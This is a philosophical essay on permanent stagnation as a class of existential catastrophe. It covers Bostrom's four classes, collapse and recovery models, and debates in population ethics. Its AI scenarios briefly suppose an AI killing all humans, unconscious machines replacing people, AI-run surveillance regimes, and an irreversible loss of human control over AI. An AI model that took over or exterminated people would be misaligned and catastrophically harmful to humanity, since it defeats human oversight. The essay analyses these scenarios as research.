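# Permanent stagnation as a class of existential catastrophe

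## What permanent stagnation means and how to tell it from the other classes

Permanent stagnation is a possible future in which humanity survives but never develops technology close to the limit of what is feasible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it one of four classes of existential catastrophe in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He defines an existential risk as a risk of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. He set out the four classes partly because most earlier discussion had dealt only with extinction, and humanity could survive but still lose that potential.

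Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all Earth-originating intelligent life, not only *Homo sapiens*, and "intelligent" to mean able to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He defines humanity this broadly because he thinks a biological species is not what we have reason to value. If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, that need not be a disaster and might be very good. "Technological maturity" means having capabilities that give economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilization could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, and build computers powerful enough to emulate whole human brains. Today's world would fall far short of maturity even if it were ten times richer.

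With those two terms in hand, a reader can find the class of any scenario by asking four questions in order.

1. Does Earth-originating intelligent life die out before it reaches technological maturity? If so, the scenario is human extinction.
2. If it lives on, does it ever reach maturity? If it never does, the scenario is permanent stagnation.
3. If it does reach maturity, does it do so in a way that secures only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can feasibly put right? That is flawed realization.
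4. If the start was good, do later events ruin humanity's prospects for good? That is subsequent ruination.

A future that avoids all four classes is not an existential catastrophe, even though it must eventually end. Bostrom counts a civilization that dies with the universe as an existential success if it has made reasonably good use of its time.

Stagnation has three subclasses. In unrecovered collapse, much of present economic and technological capability disappears and never comes back. In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below technological maturity. In recurrent collapse, civilization repeatedly falls and recovers for a very long time without ever reaching technological maturity. These futures have little in common besides the missing technology. The class includes both a population of a few thousand foragers and a prosperous world of ten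 billion people with excellent hospitals.

### Crunches and plateaus

Permanent stagnation had two forerunners in Bostrom's own work, and neither matches it exactly. One is the "crunch", which *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) named alongside bangs, shrieks and whimpers. In a crunch, human life continues in some form, but humankind permanently loses the chance to develop into "posthumanity", a society of beings with much greater mental and physical capacities and much longer lives. The causes Bostrom listed were exhausted resources, a misguided world government or some other static social order, genetic decline, the technical difficulty of reaching posthumanity, and a catch-all for unforeseen causes.

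The other three old classes have changed more. A bang was a *sudden* extinction, whereas the 2013 extinction class covers extinction at any speed, as long as it comes before maturity. The whimpers, which were slow declines of a posthuman civilization, are now split between two classes. Evolutionary competition that erodes everything people care about falls under flawed realization, and conquest by hostile aliens falls under subsequent ruination.

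*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009) sorted all futures, good and bad, into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Two of the three subclasses of stagnation, recurrent collapse and plateau, come from this scheme. The third, unrecovered collapse, had no category of its own because Bostrom found it hard to think of a plausible case. The threshold for rising above a plateau was also much lower than it is now. A world counted as posthuman if it had any one of several features, such as a population above one trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years. A civilization that levelled off for ever with a life expectancy of 600 would therefore have been posthuman under the 2009 definition, but it is stagnant under the 2013 one unless the rest of its technology is also near the maximum. *The concept of existential risk* (Bostrom 2011) had announced an improved classification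 in between. Replacing posthumanity with technological maturity made the category of stagnation much wider, so the three papers are not all about the same thing.

### Facts first, values later

Bostrom remarks that extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, while flawed realization and subsequent ruination have normative ones. Whether intelligent life has died out is a question of fact, and so is whether its technology ever came near the maximum, however hard that may be to establish. But judging that a mature civilization has realized "a small part" of the possible value requires some view about what is valuable. Bostrom compares these normative criteria to the concept of democracy. We don't need a moral theory to see that a black hole isn't a democracy, but we can't classify some states without making a value judgment.

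Whether a plateau counts as permanent stagnation does not depend on how pleasant life is there. A plateau on which everybody is healthy, free and content counts just as much as one under a tyrant. Readers tend to resist this, and one can reply that the contented plateau is no catastrophe. Bostrom leaves room for that reply, since on his account existential catastrophes are not bad by definition.

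The definition of stagnation still fits the general definition of existential risk imperfectly, because the general definition refers to *desirable* development and the definition of stagnation contains no value word. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains that one can replace the value words in a partly evaluative concept with descriptive terms that one believes pick out the cases that matter. The choice of terms depends on one's moral and empirical beliefs, so a person with different beliefs will see a wider gap between the two versions. "Never reaches technological maturity" looks like such a substitute. It works as a test for missing out on most of what the future could hold, provided one already agrees with Bostrom that most of it would depend on mature technology.

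### Five scenarios with AI

(a) *An AI kills all humans and goes on to develop everything physics allows.* Nearly everyone would call this human extinction. Read literally, Bostrom's definitions make it flawed realization, because the AI comes from Earth and can do science, so "humanity" in the defined sense survives and reaches maturity. If the AI fills its territory with something worthless, the result is dismal and beyond repair, but if it creates flourishing minds instead, there may be no existential catastrophe at all, even though all humans were killed. Greaves similarly accepts that a takeover by other entities need not be an existential catastrophe, and that even an AI that feels nothing might create large numbers of beings whose lives go well.

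The older paper, however, suggests that a machine does not count as "life". In 2002 Bostrom listed among the bangs a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every intellectual field) that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem. A bang is by definition the end of Earth-originating intelligent life, so he apparently did not count the calculator as intelligent life. He listed a superintelligence that takes over and pursues faulty goals among the shrieks, in which some form of posthumanity does arise. The 2013 paper has no entry for an AI that wipes out humanity, but its treatment of the next scenario suggests an answer to whether a machine counts as life.

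(b) *Unconscious machines replace people.* This is Bostrom's example of "unconsummated realization", the kind of flawed realization in which humanity has mature technology but fails to put it to good use. The machines are rich and capable, but arguably no one is conscious to enjoy any of it. Since Bostrom classes this as flawed realization rather than extinction, the machines must count as humanity whether or not they are conscious, and the same must hold for the AI in (a). But the best extinction-based definition in Greaves's survey refers to Earth-originating, intelligent, *sentient* life, and under that definition, replacing everybody with unconscious machines is premature extinction.

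(c) *A regime uses AI surveillance to block new technology.* If the block is permanent, this is plateauing. Bostrom suggests that ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. But in 2009 he had argued that global mind control, or surveillance intense enough to keep human development on a fixed path, might change the human condition so much that the result would count as posthuman and no longer as a plateau. This difficulty is smaller under the 2013 standard, because watching everyone is still far from near-maximal control over nature. It doesn't disappear, for a reason given below.

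(d) *The same regime governs with mature technology.* Daily life for its subjects may be exactly as it was in (c), but this case is flawed realization, provided that the regime wastes most of what its technology could achieve and nobody can put this right. In the 2002 paper, likewise, a world government that holds back technology was a crunch, and an intolerant one that chooses to realize very little of what a posthuman world could contain was a shriek. Classifying a case of "permanent global totalitarianism" therefore requires knowing what the regime is able to build. Bostrom lists both stagnation and flawed realization as possible results in a footnote on global surveillance.

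(e) *A good mature civilization is destroyed later.* This is subsequent ruination, and Bostrom thinks its main source might be an encounter with hostile outsiders. It differs from "ephemeral realization", a kind of flawed realization in which a civilization starts well but is doomed by the way humanity reached maturity. Suppose AI systems split into hostile factions a thousand years after maturity. The scenario is flawed realization if the original arrangement made the split inevitable, and subsequent ruination if the arrangement was sound and something later broke it. An observer at the time of the split might find it hard to tell which.

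### Why superintelligence leaves little room for stagnation

In footnote 14 of the 2013 paper, Bostrom counts a civilization as mature if it could easily and quickly develop and deploy mature technologies if it decided to, even if it has not yet built them. He therefore includes a sufficiently powerful civilization of superintelligent machines that could rapidly invent the remaining technologies.

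Superintelligence by definition includes superhuman skill at inventing things. Once a powerful enough superintelligence exists, humanity has already reached maturity, even if no probe has left the solar system. Anything that goes wrong after that may be just as terrible, but it can't be stagnation and must be classed as bad use or later ruin.

If the AI that runs the surveillance in scenario (c) could work out all the forbidden technologies in a few years, the regime is already mature and is merely declining to use what it has, so (c) becomes (d). Similarly, in one of Bostrom's examples of flawed realization, a small population scrapes by in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological capabilities go unused, which would look like a collapse from the outside.

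The room that remains for stagnation lies in the words "sufficiently powerful". A system might outthink every human being and still lack the energy, the factories or the freedom to develop the rest quickly. Bostrom had considered a version of this in 2002, in a footnote about a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. It would have to be so limited that it did not itself amount to a form of posthumanity, or else the case was a shriek. (The footnote asks whether the case could be a "whimper", but it hangs from the list of crunches, and "crunch" must be what Bostrom meant.)

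The availability rule is also awkward because it can put two societies that make the same choice in different classes. If both refuse for ever to develop further technology, one that could develop everything within ten years is mature, while one that would need a thousand years of research is stagnant. Bostrom gives no figure for how quick "quickly" is. This hardly matters for most historical and near-future scenarios, since nobody in them is close to maturity. It matters more for a civilization that stops just short of the technologies that would give it all the others.

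### Three places where the definitions blur

The worst overlap is between recurrent collapse and human extinction. Bostrom concedes that the cycles do eventually end, after a very long time, with humanity going extinct before it reaches maturity. The paper defines human extinction as dying out before maturity, so these cases fit both classes. In 2009 Bostrom had avoided this overlap by counting a series of collapses that ends in extinction as extinction, and keeping "recurrent collapse" for cycles that repeat indefinitely.

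Plateaus raise the same problem as the cycles. A stagnant civilization might never leave Earth, as Bostrom also notes, and the brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in perhaps a billion years, so a plateau that lasts until then also ends in premature extinction. Taken literally, the first question would cover most of the cases meant for the second. A sensible solution is to read "survives" as "survives for a very long time". The 2013 paper gives no duration, but the 2009 paper suggests a hundred thousand years "for specificity" when it discusses extinction, and one could borrow that. Ten collapses in fifty thousand years followed by the death of the last human would then be extinction, while the same pattern over ten million years would be recurrent collapse. The cut-off is arbitrary, but it matters little except to someone adding up the probabilities of the four classes, who must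 avoid counting the same future twice.

Because the definition includes the word "never", nobody living on a plateau can know that they are in permanent stagnation. A breakthrough even a million years later would show that they were not. Greaves raises the same problem for any definition that depends on how things turn out. Shortly after a global totalitarian takeover, an observer might reasonably call it an existential catastrophe, but could not be certain that it would last. She considers a dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch", which is very likely to last until humanity dies out but has around a one per cent chance of being overthrown. She thinks we should still be able to call this takeover an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, so she prefers to define the term by the loss of *expected* value.

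Bostrom's definition of stagnation doesn't allow that. If the hatch opens and humanity goes on to reach mature technology, the long dictatorship was only a delay, not permanent stagnation. One can still speak of the *risk* of permanent stagnation, and say after the takeover that the risk is 99 per cent (if the dictatorship also blocks technology). But one can only forecast that an existing society will stagnate permanently, not establish that it has.

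"Feasible" is also ambiguous. The 2002 list of crunches includes "technological arrest", in which the transition to a posthuman world proves too difficult ever to make. It is unclear how to classify this case now that the standard is the feasible maximum. If no amount of effort could ever produce a technology, one could say that it was not feasible, so humanity reached maturity without it and did not stagnate. Or one could say that it was feasible because physics permits it, and that humanity failed to achieve it. Bostrom describes the maximum as what could be achieved "in the fullness of time and in the absence of catastrophic defeaters". This seems to favour the first reading, on which a civilization that had done all it could would be mature, even at a disappointing level.

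### Where Ord would put a comfortable plateau

The best-known alternative comes from another Oxford philosopher, Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he divides existential catastrophes by the kind of future that becomes fixed: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilization is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia). In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord illustrated collapse with a ruined environment that reduces people to foragers forever, and dystopia with a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

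Ord does not separate his classes by level of technology, so they do not match Bostrom's. Scenarios (c) and (d), which Bostrom puts in different classes, are both unrecoverable dystopias in Ord's scheme. Bostrom's stagnation class, in turn, is split among Ord's classes. Unrecovered collapse falls under unrecoverable collapse, recurrent collapse presumably falls under extinction because its last cycle ends there, and plateauing under a tyrant is a dystopia.

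The remaining case is plateauing without a tyrant. A writer signing as H.F. sketched such a world on the Effective Altruism Forum, in which humans remain the dominant intelligent species for more than ten thousand years, human-level AI either never arrives or stays banned, and nobody uploads their mind to a computer. H.F. later stopped believing that a permanent stall was realistic. Suppose life in this world is good and never changes. Humanity has not gone extinct, and civilization has not collapsed. If one looks at the lives in it, it seems false to call this world "terrible", with "little or no value".

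A comfortable plateau can still be a dystopia if one compares it with what might have been. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Dystopia* (2023) defines the word as a civilization devoid of most value, and reports that Ord distinguishes undesired, enforced and desired dystopias according to whether none, some or most of the people living there want them. A comfortable plateau would have to be a desired one. Ord probably needs this comparative reading, because his general definition of an existential catastrophe, which Greaves quotes as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, would cover a comfortable plateau whose inhabitants could never leave it. Otherwise, such a plateau would be an existential catastrophe that fits none of his three types of existential catastrophe. But the comparative reading also means using "dystopia" for a society that most of its members like and that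 a visitor from the present might envy.

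## How likely a collapse or plateau is to last

A scenario of permanent stagnation needs a cause that stops progress and a reason why progress never restarts. The cause is usually much easier to think of. A nuclear war could plausibly bring down global civilization, but Bostrom would expect the survivors or their descendants to rebuild it eventually. He asks anyone who predicts a collapse without recovery to explain why no one would rebuild.

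*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise argues that people who predict an irreversible collapse caused by AI must explain why recovery would fail, because evidence that something could go badly wrong does not show this. But the paper does not require a recovery to reproduce today's technologies, so some of what it counts as recovery could still be stagnation in Bostrom's sense.

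### Rebuilding after a collapse

In a footnote, Bostrom suggests three possible reasons why a collapse might be permanent. The collapse might permanently destroy some resource that recovery depends on. The human gene pool might degenerate irreversibly. Or somebody might discover a way for tiny groups to bring down civilization, and nobody could then erase the knowledge.

Genetic decline is the least plausible of these. Inbreeding would threaten a few hundred survivors, but a group that small is more likely to die out than to stagnate for a million years, and in a larger population natural selection would keep removing harmful mutations. Dangerous knowledge is more worrying, because a weapon that physics allows once would be possible for every later civilization too. But to cause permanent stagnation, the weapon would have to be simple enough to build after a collapse, without laboratories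 or supply chains. If it needed an advanced economy, people could rebuild to that point before anyone used it again, and the result would be recurrent collapse instead.

Fossil fuel is the usual example of a lost resource. The first industrial revolution ran on coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and people have since burned much of it. Most of the remaining oil is too deep to reach without modern drilling. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill treats this as a reason, apart from the climate, to leave coal in the ground. Without easy coal, survivors could still smelt iron with charcoal, generate electricity from rivers, and use scrap steel from ruined cities, which is much easier to work with than ore. Growth might be slow, but the lack of easy coal would make a collapse permanent only if it made industry impossible at any speed, and nobody has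 shown that.

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (2022), Luisa Rodriguez asked whether survivors could repeat the agricultural and industrial revolutions. She concluded that they could industrialize again, but perhaps much more slowly than before, because they would have fewer resources and would have to relearn crucial skills. The "demonstration effect" would help them: unlike the people of 1700, they would know that an industrial society is possible. The post is now labelled "outdated research", so it is better used as a survey of the considerations than as a current estimate.

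Others are at least as hopeful. Ladish (2020) expected full recovery within a few decades to a couple of hundred years. MacAskill also thinks civilization would probably recover, even from the death of 99% of humanity, which would leave about 80 million people. According to *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video summary of his chapter on collapse, getting back to today's level could take centuries. In a comment below it, the existential-risk researcher Haydn Belfield gave the main conclusion of his own book chapter, that a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or to be unrecoverable.

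These opinions are not independent. Rodriguez drew heavily on conversations with Belfield and thanks MacAskill for guidance on the project. The opinions also rest on very little historical evidence. Farming arose separately in several parts of the world, but the industrial revolution happened only once, so it may have been a fluke. But it spread so quickly from Britain that no other society had much time to industrialize independently.

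Even a small chance of recovery in each century makes eventual recovery likely if it persists for long enough. Suppose a pre-industrial society has a 1% chance of industrializing in any given century. The chance that it is still pre-industrial is about 37% after 10,000 years and below 1% after 50,000 years. A collapse is therefore permanent only if some obstacle keeps the chance of recovery very close to zero, or if the survivors die out before they recover.

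### Collapse after collapse

Recurrent collapse needs a more unusual cause, one that can bring down global civilization without killing everyone. According to Bostrom, it must also be able to strike again each time people rebuild to a certain level, however differently they start out and however hard they try to learn from their predecessors. A nuclear war might cause one such collapse, but it is hard to see why every later civilization would also build the bombs, use them, and leave survivors.

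Bostrom also thinks the pattern would probably break eventually. For it to continue, the level of technology has to stay above what people need to survive and below maturity, a range he regards as narrow. The longer the period, the more likely humanity is to leave that range, either by reaching maturity or by collapsing without recovering and perhaps going extinct. He applies the same argument to plateaus.

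Suppose each cycle has a 90% chance of leading to another. About 35% of histories are still cycling after 10 cycles, and about 0.003% after 100. If the chance is 99%, the cycling lasts longer but still eventually ends, with 37% of histories still cycling after 100 cycles and 0.004% after 1,000.

Now suppose we give 5% credence to an unbreakable trap, meaning something that guarantees another collapse and another recovery every time. The chance that humanity is still cycling after *n* cycles is then

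0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9ⁿ

The probability that the cycles are still going is 38% after 10 cycles and just over 5% after 100. It never falls below 5%, which is the credence given to a trap. People living after the hundredth collapse should be more than 99.9% sure that they are in a trap, because nearly all the histories without one would have ended by then. The probability that the cycles are permanent therefore depends almost entirely on our credence in traps, and hardly at all on whether the chance of another cycle without a trap is 90% or 80%. Even 5% may be too high, since a trap would have to stop people from dying out as well as from escaping.

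A constant 90% is too simple. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* divides recovery into separate states, such as pre-industrial, industrial and multiplanetary, and considers the transitions between them, so one can ask which transition would have to be blocked for a collapse or plateau to last.

Bostrom also asks why we are in the first cycle if civilization usually collapses and recovers many times, with similar populations each time. Everybody lives in the first cycle if history has only one, but only 1% of people do if it has 100 equal cycles. If we reason as though each of us were a random draw from everyone in our history, our position is evidence for the single-cycle history by a factor of 100 to 1. Bostrom thinks this kind of reasoning might make extinction or transformation more likely than one would naively suppose. The reasoning is controversial, and under a rival rule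 we should also favour histories in proportion to the number of people they contain, which exactly cancels the factor of 100.

### A simulated thousand years

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated collapse and recovery in ten imagined futures, running each one 200 times over 1,000 years. Each year, a civilization adds a fixed amount to its technology and uses up a fixed amount of its resources. It collapses when the resources run out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology, lies dormant (usually for some decades), and starts again with a fraction of its original resources.

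Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. "Big Brother is Watching", an authoritarian world short of resources, collapsed nearly ten times on average. "Living with the Land", a low-impact society with severe collapses, was active only 38% of the time. Two futures were active throughout. In most of the collapse-prone futures, the results depended mainly on how fast people used up resources and how much of those resources recovered after a collapse.

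Blanco and colleagues state that their settings for collapse and recovery are consistent assumptions and do not come from observation. Much of the outcome follows directly from such choices, so it is not evidence that recurrent collapse is likely. The two futures that never collapse, for example, use up no resources and face no disasters. The 38% for "Living with the Land" also follows from simple arithmetic. That future starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. After each collapse it lies dormant for 100 years and then regains 60 units, which last 24 years. It is therefore active for 384 of the 1,000 years.

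The simulation cannot show whether any of this would be permanent, because civilizations in it always recover from collapse and no technology frees them from their resource limits. "Living with the Land" would therefore repeat its 124-year cycle for as long as the program ran. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that real technology can open up new resources, for example through nuclear fusion. This is one way a real civilization might escape such a cycle.

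### A regime that never falls

A global regime that blocked new technology would cause a permanent plateau without any disaster, provided that it never fell or lifted the ban. National governments fall to foreign enemies, revolts and quarrels over succession, or change their policies. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and surveillance might prevent revolts. But every generation of rulers would still have to support the ban, including those who could gain a great deal by breaking it.

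As with the cycles, a small yearly risk adds up over time. If the regime has a 0.1% chance of losing control in any year, it is more likely than not to fall within 700 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million. No human institution has lasted long enough to show that a risk this low is achievable. Anyone who thinks permanent totalitarianism is likely must therefore believe that new methods of control would make this regime fundamentally different from all earlier ones.

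### Running out of researchers

A plateau could also come about without anyone wanting it. New ideas come from people, and in more than half of all countries women now have too few children to keep the population from eventually shrinking. The economist Charles Jones, in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), works out what this could do to technology. In his model, the level of technology, A, grows at the rate

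g = αN / A^β

where N is the number of people doing research, α is their productivity, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge accumulates. If N shrinks at a constant rate η, the total amount of research that people will ever do is finite. Technology then approaches a ceiling:

A_max = A₀ × (1 + βg₀/η)^(1/β)

Here A₀ and g₀ are today's level and growth rate. If technology now grows by 1% a year, the population shrinks by 1% a year, and β is 3 (roughly what economists have estimated for the United States), the ceiling is only 59% above today's level.

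Taken literally, a constant rate of population decline ends in extinction. If the population levels off instead, the same equation implies that technology keeps improving, but ever more slowly. If the remaining researchers initially produce growth of 0.1% a year and β is 3, technology takes about 330,000 years to reach ten times its present level and about 330 million years to reach a hundred times. Even ten times the present level is far from maturity, so this would be close to a permanent plateau if people survived that long.

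MacAskill has put the chance of a long stagnation this century at roughly one in three. That is not an estimate of permanent stagnation, because a long stagnation could end if a single society returned to rapid growth.

AI greatly weakens the population argument. In Jones's equation, adding even a fixed amount of research by machines to N would remove the ceiling, and the actual amount is growing fast. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. In Gan's model of a leading AI laboratory, the pace of AI research depends on computing power and the capability of existing models, but not on the number of human researchers. The paper is itself a small example of research by machines, since the AI model Claude derived and checked the algebra, wrote the simulation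 code and edited the draft under Gan's direction.

Using AI for research still takes chips and electricity, and some fields depend on slow physical experiments. But falling birth rates can now cause a lasting plateau only if something else, such as a collapse or a ban, keeps AI out of research. MacAskill's 2022 figure therefore looks too high today, at least insofar as it rests on a shortage of researchers.

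### Why a plateau may end in extinction

For a plateau to last, humanity also has to survive it. Stagnation isn't safe if a dangerous technology already exists. A world that stops developing new weapons still has its nuclear weapons, and there is some chance each year that somebody will use them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, observe that economists often weigh growth against existential risk in models where stagnation is perfectly safe.

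An earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), gives each level of technology a hazard rate, which is the chance per year of extinction or an equally complete loss of human welfare. They call this "state risk", because it comes from being in a dangerous state. The chance of surviving indefinitely is

e^(−X)

where X is the hazard added up over all future years. If technology keeps advancing, civilization spends only a limited time at each dangerous level, and X can be finite as long as later levels become safe quickly enough. If technology stops, the hazard rate never changes, X grows without limit, and the chance of survival falls to zero. At 0.1% a year, which is the figure they use for the present, a plateau has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000.

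A collapse to a primitive level without recovery could last much longer than a plateau at today's level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the risk of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 per year, so foragers with no dangerous technology might survive for roughly a million years. Recurrent collapse is less durable, because people would have to survive the dangerous period again and again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924, and suggest that with enough repeats of the past century a final catastrophe would be inevitable.

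The most questionable assumption is that the hazard rate stays constant. A regime that could block all new technology for 10,000 years could presumably also dismantle its nuclear weapons and monitor its biological laboratories, so the hazard rate might fall steadily during a plateau even without new inventions.

In the model, growth also reduces risk by making people richer. An extra unit of consumption matters less to richer people, so they give up more of it for safety, and the hazard rate first rises and then falls. In the main example, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely from today, and a sudden leap of ten years' progress adds about 0.7 percentage points. With the same values, indefinite survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. A small, stable population producing a slow, steady flow of new ideas would fall far short of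 that rate.

### When faster growth is more dangerous

Developing a technology may be more dangerous than having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the risk from development "transition risk". If all risk were of this kind, stopping would be the safest choice, because nobody would carry out the more advanced experiments. If a civilization keeps advancing, the effect of speed depends on how much it raises the yearly risk. If doubling the pace exactly doubles the yearly risk, speed makes no difference in the long run, because each experiment is equally dangerous whenever it is done. If it more than doubles the yearly risk, faster growth is more dangerous, unless governments respond by increasing safety spending enough to compensate.

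The world probably faces both kinds of risk. In that case, the safest growth rate may be limited, but it is above zero if there is any state risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post in a business newsletter, quotes the 2025 version's passage on this combination and infers that caution should never mean slowing growth. That does not follow, because a growth rate can be above zero and still be much lower than the present one.

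Faster growth can also raise risk if safety measures do not speed up too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rises with the level of technology, while protective measures improve on a fixed timetable and divide the hazard by the square of time. If technology grows more slowly than linearly, the total hazard is finite and humanity may survive, but if it grows faster than linearly, catastrophe is certain. Bad policy can have a similar effect if it is bad enough for long enough.

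In Gan's model, delaying AI development can help if a laboratory uses the time to build up safety knowledge that protects against all later AI models. A delay alone only gives a dangerous AI model more months in which to cause harm. In Gan's main scenario, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The chance falls to 8% if the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety and then follows the same development path. This assumes that safety research reaches a certain minimum productivity, and nobody has yet measured how productive it is.

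## Whether stagnation belongs in the same category as extinction

Bostrom puts permanent stagnation in the same category as extinction because he thinks it would waste almost as much value. He grades risks by scope and severity, and counts a risk as existential if it would affect all or almost all future generations and be at least "crushing", meaning that it would cause death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. Extinction clearly meets this definition. Stagnation at a comfortable level would kill nobody, and people may live better than we do, so it is crushing only by comparison with the lives that mature technology would have made possible.

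He gives two reasons for thinking this difference is enormous. Mature technology would create much more value from a given amount of matter and energy, and it would let people settle space and obtain far more of both. If he is right, nearly all the value humanity could ever create would come after technological maturity, so a civilization that never matures loses that value, just as one that dies out does.

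### What a plateau gives up

If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, that adds up to 10¹⁸ years of life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years. All of these lives could in principle be lived even if technology stayed at today's level. Bostrom also gives two larger estimates, which he considers lower bounds. One is for biological humans living across the part of the universe that we could reach, and the other is for minds running on computers in their place.

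| What maturity allows | Lives | Share that a billion-year plateau on Earth keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Biological humans on Earth | 10¹⁶ | all |
| Biological humans across the accessible universe | 10³² | one part in 10¹⁶ |
| Software minds across the accessible universe | 10⁵² | one part in 10³⁶ |

Software minds contribute more to the last figure than space settlement does. Bostrom assumes that one star can power 10⁴² computer operations per second and that a human brain needs 10¹⁷, so one star could run 10²⁵ minds at once. Over five billion years, that comes to 5 × 10³⁴ years of life, about five times his estimate for biological humans in the accessible universe. The middle row is more suitable for readers who doubt that a computer could be conscious, although even there a plateau would realize almost none of the potential.

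These technological premises don't have to be likely. Someone who gives the figure of 10⁵² only a one-in-a-billion chance should still expect 10⁴³ lives, which makes 10¹⁶ negligible by comparison. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that reasoning from extremely small chances raises unsolved problems. The moral premises matter more. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference whether a person has been born yet. He calls this a simplified version of one class of moral theories and doesn't try to prove it.

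If only biological lives on Earth count, a plateau that lasts may forfeit no lives, though people's lives might be worse than they could have been, since further progress could reduce disease and poverty. At the 0.1% yearly risk of extinction that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for the present, however, a plateau would last 1,000 years on average, and a billion people would have only 10¹⁰ lives in that time. After a permanent collapse, ten million foragers could have at most 1% of the 10¹⁶ lives, even if they survived for the full billion years. By this count, a dangerous plateau or a permanent collapse is close to extinction, while a safe plateau is very different from it.

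Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the difference between a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. His reason was that civilization could continue on Earth for another billion years. If the surviving 1% rebuilt farms and cities but never industry, much of the history Parfit had in mind could still take place. On the software estimate, however, this outcome would be almost exactly as bad as extinction.

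### Maxipok

Bostrom derives from these numbers a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it to people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and accepts that there are other moral aims. Maxipok differs from "maximin", the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. He jokes that maximin implies we should all start partying, since nobody can rule out extinction completely.

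Under maxipok, only the total probability of existential catastrophe matters, so a percentage point of stagnation counts exactly as much as a percentage point of extinction. Suppose a worldwide ban on a dangerous technology would lower the risk of extinction by five points and raise the risk of permanent stagnation by six. Maxipok rejects the ban, because the total risk goes up by one point. Give extinction a value of 0, an OK outcome a value of 1, and stagnation a value of *s*. The ban then changes expected value by

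(6*s* − 1) / 100

The policy is worth having if *s*, the value of stagnation relative to an OK outcome, is more than one-sixth. On the software estimate, *s* is about 10⁻³⁶, so maxipok gives the right answer by rejecting the policy. On the Earth-only estimate, *s* could be close to 1, and maxipok would then reject a very good policy.

### An objection from population ethics

In his figures, Bostrom counts every happy person who is never born as a loss. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so a person who is never born is no loss to anybody. A nuclear war that kills everyone is still terrible on this view, but a plateau that leaves everyone alive and comfortable may do hardly any harm.

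This leads to a practical objection to grouping stagnation with extinction. Most moral theories give strong reasons not to let eight billion people die, but far fewer imply that pleasant stagnation is a disaster. If advocates use the figure of 10⁵² to defend the whole category of "existential risks", people who reject that reasoning may conclude that the case for preventing extinction depends on it too.

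The objection is right about comfortable plateaus, but it does not apply to all stagnation. An unrecovered collapse would probably begin with billions of deaths, which are also bad on a person-affecting view. The objection also overstates how much people agree about extinction. Greaves points out that they disagree about whether premature extinction would be bad at all. It is unclear what person-affecting views imply about it, and people who care much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness are less likely to regret it. Yet some of the same people would probably regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe.

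People alive today could also benefit personally from technological maturity. Mature medicine might arrive in time to extend their lives by thousands of years, a possibility Bostrom included in a 2026 model of AI development. A plateau would then deprive them of those years. But if maturity is centuries away even without a plateau, no one now living would lose this benefit because of one.

### Whose ideal of the future?

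Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, objects that nobody can say what humanity's "potential" is without some ideal of progress. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, associate it with rising productivity and intelligence. An anarcho-primitivist might reply that life will reach its full potential when humanity goes back to hunting and gathering. To the primitivist, an unrecovered collapse could be a success. Torres thinks no facts could settle this dispute.

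In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) extend this criticism to most research on existential risk. They attribute the usual definitions of existential risk to a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximize the sum of well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future can decide what we ought to do now). Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, also describe the field's first wave as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. Cremer and Kemp imagine a society that lives sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's scheme puts this society in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, which they expect many people to find counterintuitive.

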